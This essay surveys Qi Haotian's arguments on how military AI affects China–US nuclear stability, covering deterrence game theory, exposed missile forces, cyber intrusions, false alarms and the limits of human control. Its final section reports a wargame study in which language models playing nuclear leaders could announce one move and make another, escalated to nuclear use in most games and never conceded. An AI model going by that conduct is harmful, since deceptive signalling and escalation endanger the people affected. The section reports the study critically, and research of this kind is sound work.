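# Qi Haotian on how artificial intelligence affects military strategic stability

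## Who Qi Haotian is and what he first argued in 2021

Qi Haotian (祁昊天) is a Chinese scholar of international security who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the military relationship between China and the United States. He argues that military AI can make that relationship more dangerous in two ways. It may work so well that one side fears for its nuclear forces and both sides have less time to decide, or it may work badly and cause commanders to misjudge the situation.

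Qi is a tenured associate professor in the Department of National Security Studies at Peking University's School of International Studies. Peking University's page *Qi Haotian* lists his research areas as technological transition and national security, military strategy and technology, conflict management, and the methodology of social science. He also teaches game theory, and his reasoning about deterrence reflects this.

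Qi makes his argument in three texts. The first is a three-page essay for policy readers, published in April 2021 in Kim (2021), *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition*, a report from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which the US Congress founded. Qi expanded the essay for academic readers in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability* (2022), a 22-page article in *China International Strategy Review*, the journal of a Peking University institute where he is now a senior research fellow. The third text was published in June 2026 in English and Chinese. The English version, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026), is on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. The Chinese version is a chapter in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("Development, application and governance of AI in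 China and the US"), a report by the AI project group of a Tsinghua University research centre. Since October 2019, that centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held fourteen rounds of Track II dialogue on AI (talks between scholars and former officials outside government channels).

Qi sets out his position in three texts, and the 2022 article repeats much of the 2021 essay word for word. Peking University lists two Chinese articles from 2023 under his name, but they are about national security as an academic discipline and as a system, not AI. He may have written more in Chinese on AI and strategic stability.

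### Strategic stability

Nuclear strategists distinguish a first strike, which is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, from a second strike, in which the victim retaliates with whatever survives. If two rivals each know that the other could still destroy several of their cities after the worst possible attack, neither can gain by attacking first, however hostile they are. A government that trusts its weapons to survive also has time to find out what is happening. Mutual vulnerability can therefore deter an attack. This deterrence weakens if one side believes it could disarm the other, or if the other side fears this and feels pressure to "use it or lose it", meaning to fire early because its weapons may not survive.

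Qi explains the same logic with game theory. Players who expect to meet only once have little reason to hold back. The possibility of a second strike means there is always another round, and expecting it keeps both sides restrained.

Strategic stability between China and the United States depends mostly on whether Chinese nuclear weapons would survive an American first strike. Li Bin, a nuclear security expert at Tsinghua University who wrote one of the opening essays in Kim's report, argues that the size of the American arsenal has little effect on this. The number of Chinese warheads left after a strike is proportional to the number of China's long-range mobile weapons, and depends mainly on how well the United States can find them. If China hypothetically had a hundred mobile missiles, an attacker who could locate ninety would leave ten for retaliation, and one who could locate ninety-nine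 would leave one. Li lists AI-enhanced image recognition among the technologies that could help find them.

Li's traditional definition of strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability exists when neither state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis, and arms-race stability exists when neither has an incentive to engage in an arms race. Ding and Jiang (2025) use the same division in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI-enabled armaments on China–US strategic stability"). They put the danger of pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation under crisis stability, and competition in AI weapons, weaker control of technology and growing secrecy under arms-race stability.

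Some Chinese scholars reject such a narrow definition. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes two schools. The holistic school, influential among academics and diplomats, treats nuclear weapons as part of the wider political relationship, while the reductionist school considers only the two incentives. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who wrote the American counterpart to Li's essay, thinks observers exaggerate the gap between the countries, since experts in both share the two basic concepts.

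Qi does not define "strategic stability" in the 2021 essay. Most of the dangers he describes concern crisis stability. He discusses arms races only briefly and calls the question of whether one in AI is already under way "open, and largely definitional".

### Intelligentised warfare and narrow AI

Intelligentised warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the Chinese military's term for warfare with AI built into forces and command. Chinese planners place it last in a sequence, after mechanisation and "informatisation", the military use of information technology. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, trace the term through official documents. The Chinese text of the 2015 defence white paper used "intelligentised", which the official English version translated as "smart". In October 2017, Xi Jinping called on the Communist Party's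 congress to speed up the development of an intelligent military, and the 2019 white paper used the full phrase "intelligentised warfare". Some senior officers expect a great deal from this, including Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, who predicted "a profound military revolution".

Qi is less enthusiastic, and points out in the 2021 essay that in November 2020 a Chinese military spokesman, Senior Colonel Ren Guoqiang, said the People's Liberation Army had finished mechanisation but was still working toward informatisation. Qi adds that, according to other official reports, robust informatised forces were still a long way off, so the army was planning for the third stage well before it had completed the second.

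His caution also rests on what he calls narrow AI, meaning systems that do only the specific tasks engineers trained them for. He contrasts it with general AI, a hypothetical kind that could handle a broad range of tasks at a human level. In 2021 he classed every existing system as narrow. He described machine learning as the most common approach and as suited to particular problems in fairly simple settings. That description fits today's general-purpose models poorly, because they write, program and plan across many fields. But his underlying worry is that an army would use a system in conditions different from those in which it learned. That worry still applies to broader models, because they too have never been exposed to a war between two major nuclear powers.

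### The workshops and the essay

Qi wrote the essay for a project that USIP ran through its Asia Center in late 2020. Six Chinese and six American experts took part in workshops and then wrote parallel essays, one from each country on each of six subjects: strategic stability in general, nuclear forces, conventional missiles and missile defence, space, cyberspace and AI. The essays are headed "Chinese Perspective" and "US Perspective", but the experts did not write on behalf of their governments.

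The project took place when there was little other contact. Roberts says in Kim's report that Beijing had rebuffed every post-Cold War American president who sought talks on the strategic military relationship. An American-funded "track 1.5" nuclear dialogue, which included both officials and outside experts, had also recently stopped after about fifteen years.

Qi begins by comparing the American and Chinese militaries. The Pentagon's unclassified budget for AI development grew from $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021 and supported more than six hundred projects. One of them, Project Maven, has applied deep learning since 2017 to the footage that American drones collect in the Middle East. For China, he cites the national AI plan of 2017, which set a target of a core AI industry worth over 150 billion renminbi by 2020. He also says the plan aims for world-leading AI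 "investment" by 2030, which looks like a slip, because the passage that Su and Yuan translate concerns theories, technologies and applications. Overall, he finds the two programmes alike. Both militaries want algorithms to collect and combine data faster so that people can spend their time on analysis, and both increasingly rely on algorithms to coordinate command, logistics and weapons.

He then describes five ways in which military AI could undermine stability:

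- Systems trained on limited data may misread unfamiliar situations.
- Commanders may be unable to tell why a system reached its answer.
- Better surveillance and targeting may expose a weaker country's nuclear forces.
- AI may let conventional weapons threaten nuclear ones, which blurs the line between the two kinds of operation.
- Speed may carry a crisis into war before diplomats can act.

The first two dangers come from AI's weaknesses and the other three from its strengths. Qi does not make this division in 2021, but it becomes the framework of the 2022 article.

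The essay offers little evidence. Its eight endnotes cite budget papers, official documents, a definition and one article on nuclear deterrence, but no trial of a military AI system and no crisis in which one played a part. Qi reasons from the known properties of machine learning to the effects they would probably have under the pressure of a confrontation. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show how likely any of the five outcomes is or which matters most.

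Qi also writes from the viewpoint of the weaker nuclear power. When he names countries in his account of exposed nuclear forces, he describes how the United States might track and target China's forces and so weaken its deterrent. This fits the arsenals of the time, since Li calls China's force "tiny" beside the American one. But Qi offers no matching case in which Chinese AI alarms the United States.

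### Crisis simulation as a stabilising use

Qi sets one benefit against the five dangers. He argues that AI can improve war games, exercises in which players or programs act as governments and commanders in a conflict. According to the 2021 essay, such games can now include many interacting roles, and organisers can adjust variables to explore how weapons, allies and other factors shape a crisis. He attributes the gain to "evolutionary learning", a term he doesn't explain but which usually means that a program keeps and varies the strategies that did well in earlier rounds. He thinks the games stabilise relations because decision-makers can see the consequences of what they might do.

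He gives no example, but a government might, for instance, plan to disperse its mobile missiles early in a crisis, purely to protect them. Its staff could simulate the crisis many times, changing the timing of the dispersal, the behaviour of an ally or the quality of the rival's surveillance. If the simulated rival often mistook the dispersal for preparation to fire, the government would learn of the danger before a real crisis and could change the plan or prepare an explanation.

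All this depends on how the simulated rival behaves. Qi's 2022 article gives a reason to doubt that it would behave realistically, although he does not apply the point to war games. He writes that mainstream AI relies on "a strong assumption of rational choice" and so treats decision-makers as much alike, although warring parties differ in important ways. A war game built on that assumption could mislead American planners into thinking a threat would make Beijing back down, because the simulated Chinese leaders would weigh risks as American leaders do. Planners also have almost nothing to check the results against, because nuclear powers have rarely fought each other.

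Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, raises another difficulty in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, where he replies to Sisson on how to rank the risks of military AI. He considers scenario-based simulation more feasible than estimating probabilities, because the data needed for such estimates do not exist. But he thinks simulation is incomplete, because nobody can foresee every plausible future.

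Even an accurate war game may not calm leaders, although Qi assumes that the consequences it shows will be sobering. If the simulation showed that a first strike would probably succeed, or that the side that waits tends to lose, leaders would have a reason to act early. It is therefore safer to use war games to find paths to escalation that planners had overlooked than to forecast what an opponent will do. Qi repeated the passage almost unchanged in 2022 but does not mention crisis simulation in the 2026 essay.

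### Lora Saalman's paired essay

Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote the American essay on AI in Kim's report. She and Qi agree on the central nuclear danger, though they do not respond to each other directly. She writes that machine learning applied to satellite data could help anticipate the movements of China's road-mobile missiles, and that China depends heavily on those movements to protect them. She is more cautious about submarines. Chinese experts worry that unmanned vessels will find them. Naval specialists tend to be sceptical, though such vessels could watch the narrow passages submarines must travel through. Like Qi, she counts simulation as a benefit.

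However, her account of the benefits is much fuller than Qi's. She divides the subject into early warning and surveillance, tracking and delivery of weapons, cyber operations, and verification, and finds benefits in each. AI could give leaders a better picture when time is short, predict when parts of a nuclear system need maintenance, and help inspectors monitor compliance with arms control treaties. Most of these benefits have drawbacks. For instance, the tools that protect a nuclear command system can also help an attacker undermine it. Qi later agreed with her about verification, which his 2022 article mentioned as a way to make AI more stabilising.

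Qi and Saalman also emphasize different causes of failure. Qi focuses on machine learning, which can fail in an unfamiliar environment even without enemy interference, though he also mentions deliberate manipulation. Saalman says little about training data and nothing about unexplained outputs. She is more concerned with adversaries who forge orders or poison surveillance data, and with unmanned craft that malfunction or go missing after losing contact with their operators.

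Qi stresses US-led changes in military doctrine when he discusses the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces. Saalman also considers China's own practice of mixing them, which she connects with Chinese fears of American missile defence and a wish to deter attack. She sees the same cycle running in the other direction, since worry about future Chinese weapons could strengthen American interest in new low-yield nuclear weapons.

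Saalman also goes further than Qi on what China might do if it doubted that its forces would survive. In his essay, the weaker state joins an arms race or, under attack, uses its weapons before it loses them. Saalman considers changes that Beijing could make in peacetime. It could turn to delivery vehicles that are harder to destroy but also harder to control. It could adopt "launch on warning", which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land, or give up its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. She does not expect AI to be the deciding factor in either of these last two changes, but thinks it could accelerate such trends. Li, writing in the same report, saw no evidence that the Chinese government planned to abandon the pledge.

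## The 2022 article: how effective military AI could weaken deterrence

In the 2022 article, Qi lists six dangers that arise because AI is "quite capable", and then others that arise because it is "still largely impotent". One of the six, ethical misjudgement by machines, has more to do with AI's failures. The other five concern the future of cooperation, the exposure of nuclear forces, conventional attacks on those forces, cyber operations and speed.

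### The shadow of the future

Qi first argues from game theory that rivals hold back when they expect to deal with each other again. He argues that AI shortens this "shadow of the future" by making weapons more precise and efficient. A state that could settle a conflict with one strike would expect fewer future dealings with its rival and have less to gain from restraint.

He makes the argument only in words, but it matches a standard model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The model uses four quantities:

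- T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is how much a player values the next round compared with the present one. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever. Steady cooperation is then worth R/(1−δ) in total. Defecting at once brings T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

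δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a δ of 0.6, cooperation yields 7.5 and defection 6.5, so cooperation is the better choice. At 0.4, cooperation yields 5 and defection about 5.7, so defection is better. If δ is the chance of another round, the drop from 0.6 to 0.4 cuts the expected number of rounds from 2.5 to about 1.7, which is the kind of change Qi fears. (The formula and numbers are illustrations, not his.) AI could also raise T, the temptation to defect. If T rose to 9, the threshold would be 0.75, and cooperation would fail at a δ of 0.6 even though neither player cared less about the future.

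Nuclear deterrence fits this model only loosely. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the better move, and only the prospect of later rounds discourages it. Between two states with secure nuclear forces, retaliation would make a first strike worse than peace even if they never dealt with each other again, so it is part of the outcome of attacking rather than another round of the same game. Changing the punishment in the example to −1,000 gives a threshold of about 0.002. At that level, how much the players value the future hardly matters, as long as retaliation is certain.

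Qi also says that cooperation evolves well when the penalty for defection is "not too devastating". This condition is odd for nuclear deterrence, which relies on a devastating penalty. He may mean the loss to the betrayed player, since a state destroyed by one attack could not respond in a later round.

A crisis between nuclear powers may be closer to an assurance game, in which both sides prefer peace but each would rather strike first than be struck. Restraint then depends on what each expects the other to do. The repeated game better describes patrols, exercises and encounters in disputed waters, where each side can respond next time to what the other did. Qi mentions AI weapons in disputed territories and limited conflicts, but he doesn't explain why greater precision would make such encounters less frequent. His argument is therefore strongest where AI threatens the ability to retaliate.

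### Exposed nuclear forces

To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker has to find the launcher, distinguish it from lorries and decoys, follow it when it moves, and hit it before it moves again. Qi expects AI to help by analysing surveillance data faster, controlling networks of sensors and recognising targets automatically. Ding and Jiang give the example of American stealth drones secretly dropping sensors, and a computer system combining the data into a constantly updated picture of missile positions and patrol patterns.

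A smaller arsenal is more exposed because an attacker has to find fewer weapons to make retaliation impossible. Li Bin's example of a hundred mobile missiles shows how many would survive, but not how likely it is that none would. The following illustration, which is also not Qi's, assumes that an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If that chance is 90 per cent, the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 per cent. It rises to about 0.6 per cent if the attack is 95 per cent effective against each launcher, and to about 37 per cent at 99 per cent, so most of the danger comes with the last few percentage points of effectiveness.

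In reality, the launchers would not survive or be destroyed independently of one another, because one successful detection method might expose most of them at once and one good decoy might protect most of them. The calculation therefore understates the likelihood of both extremes.

China also has many more than 100 launchers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 nuclear warheads and 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. More than 300 of those launchers may have missiles assigned to them. If an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 475 armed launchers, nearly five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be below 1 per cent.

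The American arsenal is still about six times as large as China's. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the US military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads in January 2026, with 1,770 deployed. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the total to 5,042. They estimate that China had deployed perhaps 34 of its 620 warheads and stored the rest.

Much of China's recent growth consists of about 350 new missile silos. Satellites can find silos without AI, and silos can't move, but an attacker who doesn't know which ones contain missiles may have to target them all. AI that could identify the loaded silos would shorten the target list. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

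In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) doubt that better surveillance would change much. Wang taught at Qi's school at the time. Qi cites their article to show how poorly AI understands a complex battlefield, but does not respond to their conclusion that AI has little effect on nuclear stability.

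Their main reason is that AI can only process signals that sensors have picked up, so it cannot make up for a radar that detects nothing. Jia and Wang argue that drones would struggle to find every launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, and that a limited number of unmanned underwater vehicles would struggle to find every missile submarine in the ocean. Kristensen and colleagues similarly conclude that because China disperses its land-based missile launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas, even a large nuclear power could not prevent it from retaliating with at least some of its missiles.

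This is a strong argument that a first strike would not completely succeed, but China's forces may be easier to find once they prepare to fire. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its launchers, so in a crisis crews would have to bring the two together. Mobile units would then move to their launch sites. Improved surveillance could detect the forces during these steps, even if it could not see them inside a mountain.

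Qi adds that perceived AI capabilities can upset the nuclear balance even if they aren't real. A government that fears for its deterrent has to act on its own estimate of what its rival can do. It can count the rival's missiles, but it can't easily inspect the software the rival uses to analyse satellite images. If it underestimates that software, it might lose the means to retaliate, so it has reason to assume the worst. Mistaken confidence on the stronger side could be just as dangerous, since its leaders might attack in the false belief that they had found every launcher.

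This makes Qi's claim hard to refute on technical grounds alone. Even if Jia and Wang are right about tunnels and submarines, Beijing could still be afraid. But the claim then depends on what leaders believe, and Qi offers no evidence of their beliefs. A survey of Chinese writing by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, suggests that Chinese experts are broadly worried about AI's effect on nuclear stability but disagree about particular threats. Some Chinese analysts consider how unmanned vehicles might track missile submarines as they pass through narrow waters. The United States relies heavily on such submarines, so Chinese AI could threaten American forces too.

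### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Qi also worries that AI could allow conventional weapons to destroy nuclear ones. An attacker might see this as a way to remove the threat of retaliation without using nuclear weapons. The country under attack would still see its deterrent disappearing, and would face growing pressure to use its nuclear weapons before they were destroyed.

Chinese officials have given some reason to take this seriously. According to Kristensen and colleagues, officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, despite its no-first-use pledge. A Chinese missile exercise in November 2021 also resembled the situation Qi describes. Organisers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would kill them in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander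 ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Reports of the exercise did not say whether the unit's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

Qi's own example is less convincing. He suggests that AI could help conventional weapons destroy even hardened silos, but Jia and Wang reply that drones with conventional warheads can't do this. Kristensen and colleagues also point out that China's new silo fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

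Weapons with two roles pose a more realistic danger. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American strike meant to stop conventional attacks might destroy part of the nuclear force. Jia and Wang concede that a similar problem exists at sea and quote Li Bin and another Chinese scholar, Zhao Tong, on how it could lead to escalation. The United States might send unmanned underwater vehicles after China's attack submarines, which carry out conventional missions. Because the same vehicles could also threaten missile submarines, China might fear for its nuclear deterrent and respond forcefully, and the United States could mistake that response for aggression.

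### Cyber operations and speed

Intentions are even harder to judge in cyberspace. A country may enter a rival's network to learn what attacks the rival is planning, yet the same access could let it disable the network later. Qi draws on the idea of a cybersecurity dilemma, in which defensive measures look like preparations for an attack. He thinks US Cyber Command's doctrines of "persistent engagement" and "defending forward" have made this worse by blurring the line between offence and defence.

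An intrusion into early-warning or command systems would be especially alarming. A government whose early-warning systems failed during a crisis might not know whether a missile attack was about to follow. If it waited to find out, it might lose the ability to send orders to its forces. Qi therefore describes cyberspace as increasingly a "use it or lose it" arena, where an intrusion could prompt a country to escalate or strike first even without a physical attack.

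AI makes these intrusions easier. The Jamestown Foundation reports that AI agents can systematically find and exploit weaknesses in systems, and that AI-enabled malware can rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology worry that such attacks could paralyse nuclear systems too quickly for the victim to identify the attacker. A third party could exploit this uncertainty to set two nuclear powers against each other. AI can also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses, so it doesn't necessarily favour the attacker. But repairs made in peacetime would not help leaders interpret an unexpected intrusion during a crisis.

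Speed creates a similar problem, because military events may move faster than diplomacy. Qi fears that AI could speed up escalation from crisis to conventional war, or from conventional to nuclear war. Better surveillance could also leave less time for mediation, because each side would find targets sooner and expect its rival to do the same. Ding and Jiang cite work at Carnegie Mellon University that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut decision time from about twenty minutes to twenty seconds.

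Some of the Chinese experts in the Jamestown survey expect AI to give leaders more time to consider a response by quickly sorting real warnings from false ones. For example, if leaders had ten minutes to respond and AI cut the analysis from eight minutes to two, they would have eight minutes to decide instead of two. The gain would disappear if commanders used the faster analysis to attack sooner, or if the rival's attack sped up by as much. Qi's argument therefore depends on how militaries use the time they save.

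Jia and Wang say that countries with secure second-strike forces needn't make decisions faster, because they can absorb an attack before responding. On that reasoning, they don't need to launch on warning. Yet the Pentagon believes China is moving toward that posture. Kristensen and Korda report its assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Kristensen and colleagues warn that these developments don't prove a formal change of policy, since China may only want to disperse its forces quickly and protect them from surprise attack. The developments also don't show that American AI is the cause. Still, they suggest that China is less willing to rely on surviving a first strike than Jia and Wang assume.

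### Whether AI makes war more tempting

Qi mostly describes how a threatened country might feel pressure to fire early. Ding and Jiang go further, arguing that AI could give the United States a stronger motive to attack first. AI would improve American bombers and missiles, expose China's retaliatory forces and help American defences intercept whatever survived. These effects reinforce one another, because missile defences that could not stop a full Chinese attack might cope with a few remaining missiles.

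Jia and Wang's evidence shows broad American interest in military AI rather than a usable first-strike capability. On defence, they cite the Missile Defense Agency's work on machine learning and Pathfinder, which analyses data from North American warning sensors. But Pathfinder's demonstrated ability to track small drones is very different from the ability to stop a nuclear missile. They think AI will do little to help with the latter. Drones lack the range to reach missiles soon after launch and the speed to catch them later in flight. Better target recognition may help existing interceptors, but it won't make them cheap or the whole system reliable.

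Jia and Wang also believe AI could make conventional war less likely. Modern armed forces depend on a limited number of command centres, airfields, radars and aircraft carriers. AI-guided drone swarms would make these easier to destroy but couldn't replace them, because a large military still needs runways and powerful radars. China and the United States would each know that a war could quickly cripple its own forces, which should deter both.

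Nuclear strategists would recognise a weakness in this argument. Mutual vulnerability deters an attack only if the victim can still hit back. If the first side to strike could destroy the other's command centres and airfields, vulnerability would encourage both sides to strike early. Jia and Wang themselves say that a force which observes, decides and acts much faster than its opponent can make that opponent collapse. They suggest, as a long-term possibility, that decentralised drone swarms might survive such a blow and retaliate without support.

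## The 2022 article: how unreliable military AI could cause misjudgement

The 2022 article also covers AI that works less well than commanders expect. Qi thinks AI could contribute most to warfare by improving situational awareness, by which he means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. But he expects current AI to improve it far less than many military planners hope.

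### What machines perceive and what people understand

Qi compares people and machines in a table. He distinguishes the status of a situation (how things stand now) from its tendency (where they are heading), and perceiving a situation from comprehending it.

| | Status | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Machines are better | Machines perceive more but are worse at projecting ahead |
| **Comprehension** | People understand more but process less | People are better |

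If dozens of missile launchers left their bases during a crisis, software could count and follow them on satellite images faster than any team of analysts. But whether they were dispersing for safety or preparing to fire would depend on what the other government feared and intended, which no image shows. Qi thinks people can judge this because they have common sense, which he considers the essence of cognition. In his view, AI lacks common sense and has only "statistical inputs and probabilistic outputs".

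The table records Qi's own judgement rather than experimental results. He also writes awareness as perception multiplied by comprehension. He doesn't explain the multiplication sign, but it suggests that neither can replace the other, so a perfect count of the launchers would be useless to a commander who has no idea why they moved.

### From poor data to a misread crisis

Many of the failures Qi describes begin with training data. An overfitted model matches its training examples so closely that it performs badly on anything else. A system trained on ten years of peacetime exercises, for instance, might mistake the first week of a real crisis for an unusual exercise. Qi writes that once an opponent departs from past patterns, such a system has nothing to learn from and can't support a decision in time.

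Nuclear war is the extreme case. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2026) points out that developers would have to train any early-warning algorithm on simulated data, because there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks.

The most serious error for deterrence is confusing a bluff with a real attack. If a system classifies an attack as a bluff, the government may respond too weakly to deter its rival. The opposite error may lead the government to escalate a crisis that its rival never meant to take further.

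Enemies can also cause errors on purpose. Qi's examples are civilian: altered pixels can fool Google's image recognition, specially designed glasses can defeat most face recognition, and misspelt words can confuse programs that analyse text. He adds that a third party could, in theory, use such tricks to make two major powers misjudge each other. His one military example is the F-35 fighter, which has ten million lines of code and a record of software problems. It shows that complicated military software often fails, but it is weak evidence about machine learning.

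Other failures arise between the system and its operators. Commanders who can't tell why a system raised an alarm may distrust it even when it is right, and lose time. Operators may also mistake which mode a system is in. An air-defence crew, for example, might think their system was only tracking aircraft when it was set to fire. If people have stopped following what the automation is doing, nobody will be ready to step in when it fails. Horowitz cites a case from 2003, when false confidence in how the American Patriot missile system told friend from foe led to friendly fire.

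Qi lists ethical error as a danger of both capable and weak AI. He gives the example of American special forces in Afghanistan whose mission failed after shepherds spotted them. A system designed only for efficiency might have recommended killing the shepherds. Qi argues that because such systems learn from what succeeded or failed, they can't determine which lessons they ought to follow. This is a serious problem under the laws of war, but he doesn't explain how it would upset the balance between two nuclear powers. It might do so if the civilians killed were from the rival country and died during a crisis.

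### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Governments usually respond to such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a system takes it. In November 2024, for example, the Chinese and American presidents affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Qi concludes that keeping a human in the loop solves the problem, "but only partially."

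His reason is that machines have already shaped the decision by the time a person makes it. A commander might see a map, a ranked list of threats and a few recommended responses, all chosen by software from thousands of signals. If the software left out the evidence that an alarm was false, the commander could still refuse to fire but would have little reason to. Qi says human control is, at least in part, "doomed to be neutralized".

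That is too strong, because people can doubt what a machine shows them. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. But people often trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some of them with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

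*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) takes Qi's point further. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thinks AI will almost certainly enter the sensors, intelligence systems and networks around them. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many other systems feed information into them. An error could spread from one system to another, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they were seeing. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

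### Human on the loop and the false-alarm problem

Some military thinkers want less human control than this. With a human on the loop, a system acts without prior approval while a person supervises and can intervene. Qi illustrates the case for this with missile defence. Hypersonic weapons travel at more than ten times the speed of sound and manoeuvre to avoid detection, so a defender who waits for human approval may respond too late. Peter W. Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out, however, that such weapons are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can steer around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them.

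Qi argues that automating even a purely defensive system could be dangerous, because the system could raise false alarms and pass them up the chain of command, with a risk of "self-reinforcing escalation". For example, a false alarm might lead one country to put its forces on alert. Its rival might respond by dispersing missiles, and the first country's software might then count the dispersal as further evidence of an attack.

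Even when a warning system is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose, in an example that is not Qi's, that an attack is under way at 1 in every 100,000 checks. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. In 100 million checks there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 999. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

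The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If leaders in a severe crisis put that chance at 1 in 100, an alarm from the same system would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. If they had overestimated the danger, they would also trust the alarm too much. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm when they already expect an attack.

In the original example, a second alarm from another system with the same error rates would raise the probability of a real attack from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, but only if the two systems made their mistakes independently. If the same software interpreted both sensors, one error could produce both alarms, and the second alarm would add little evidence. Operators also can't be sure that a false-alarm rate measured in peacetime would hold in a crisis, when the rival's forces would be doing unfamiliar things.

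### Qi's technical premises in late 2026

Two premises of the 2022 article are now out of date. The first, repeated from the 2021 essay, is that all existing AI is narrow. The second is that the current family of algorithms, as Qi thought, "may be running out of potential" without breakthroughs such as efficient chips and advanced quantum computers. Chips did improve, but today's general models came from neural networks, which belong to that same family, and quantum computers played no part in their development.

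Narrow systems still exist, however, and an army may prefer a program that only recognises missile launches because it is easier to test. Horowitz limits his analysis to algorithms for specific tasks.

Qi's concerns about manipulation, unexplained outputs and missing data have held up better. Singer says that protecting AI against deliberately misleading inputs has proved very difficult, and that records of counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to other wars. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that even advanced reasoning models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, but they still can't be trained on records of a war that has never happened.

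### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London bears on Qi's claim that machines understand intentions poorly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne had three general-purpose language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

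In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model intended. The opponent saw the action but didn't know it was an accident.

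At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice from lower levels of nuclear escalation. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it made strategic threats | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
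|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

The models' predictions fit Qi's argument in part. They were usually good at forecasting an opponent that behaved consistently, which a reader of the 2022 table would not expect, but they could fail badly when the opponent changed its behaviour. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was far ahead on the eleventh turn. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and expected a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Human leaders make such mistakes too, and Payne had no human players for comparison, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better.

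The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore a poor estimate of what these models would advise in a real crisis.

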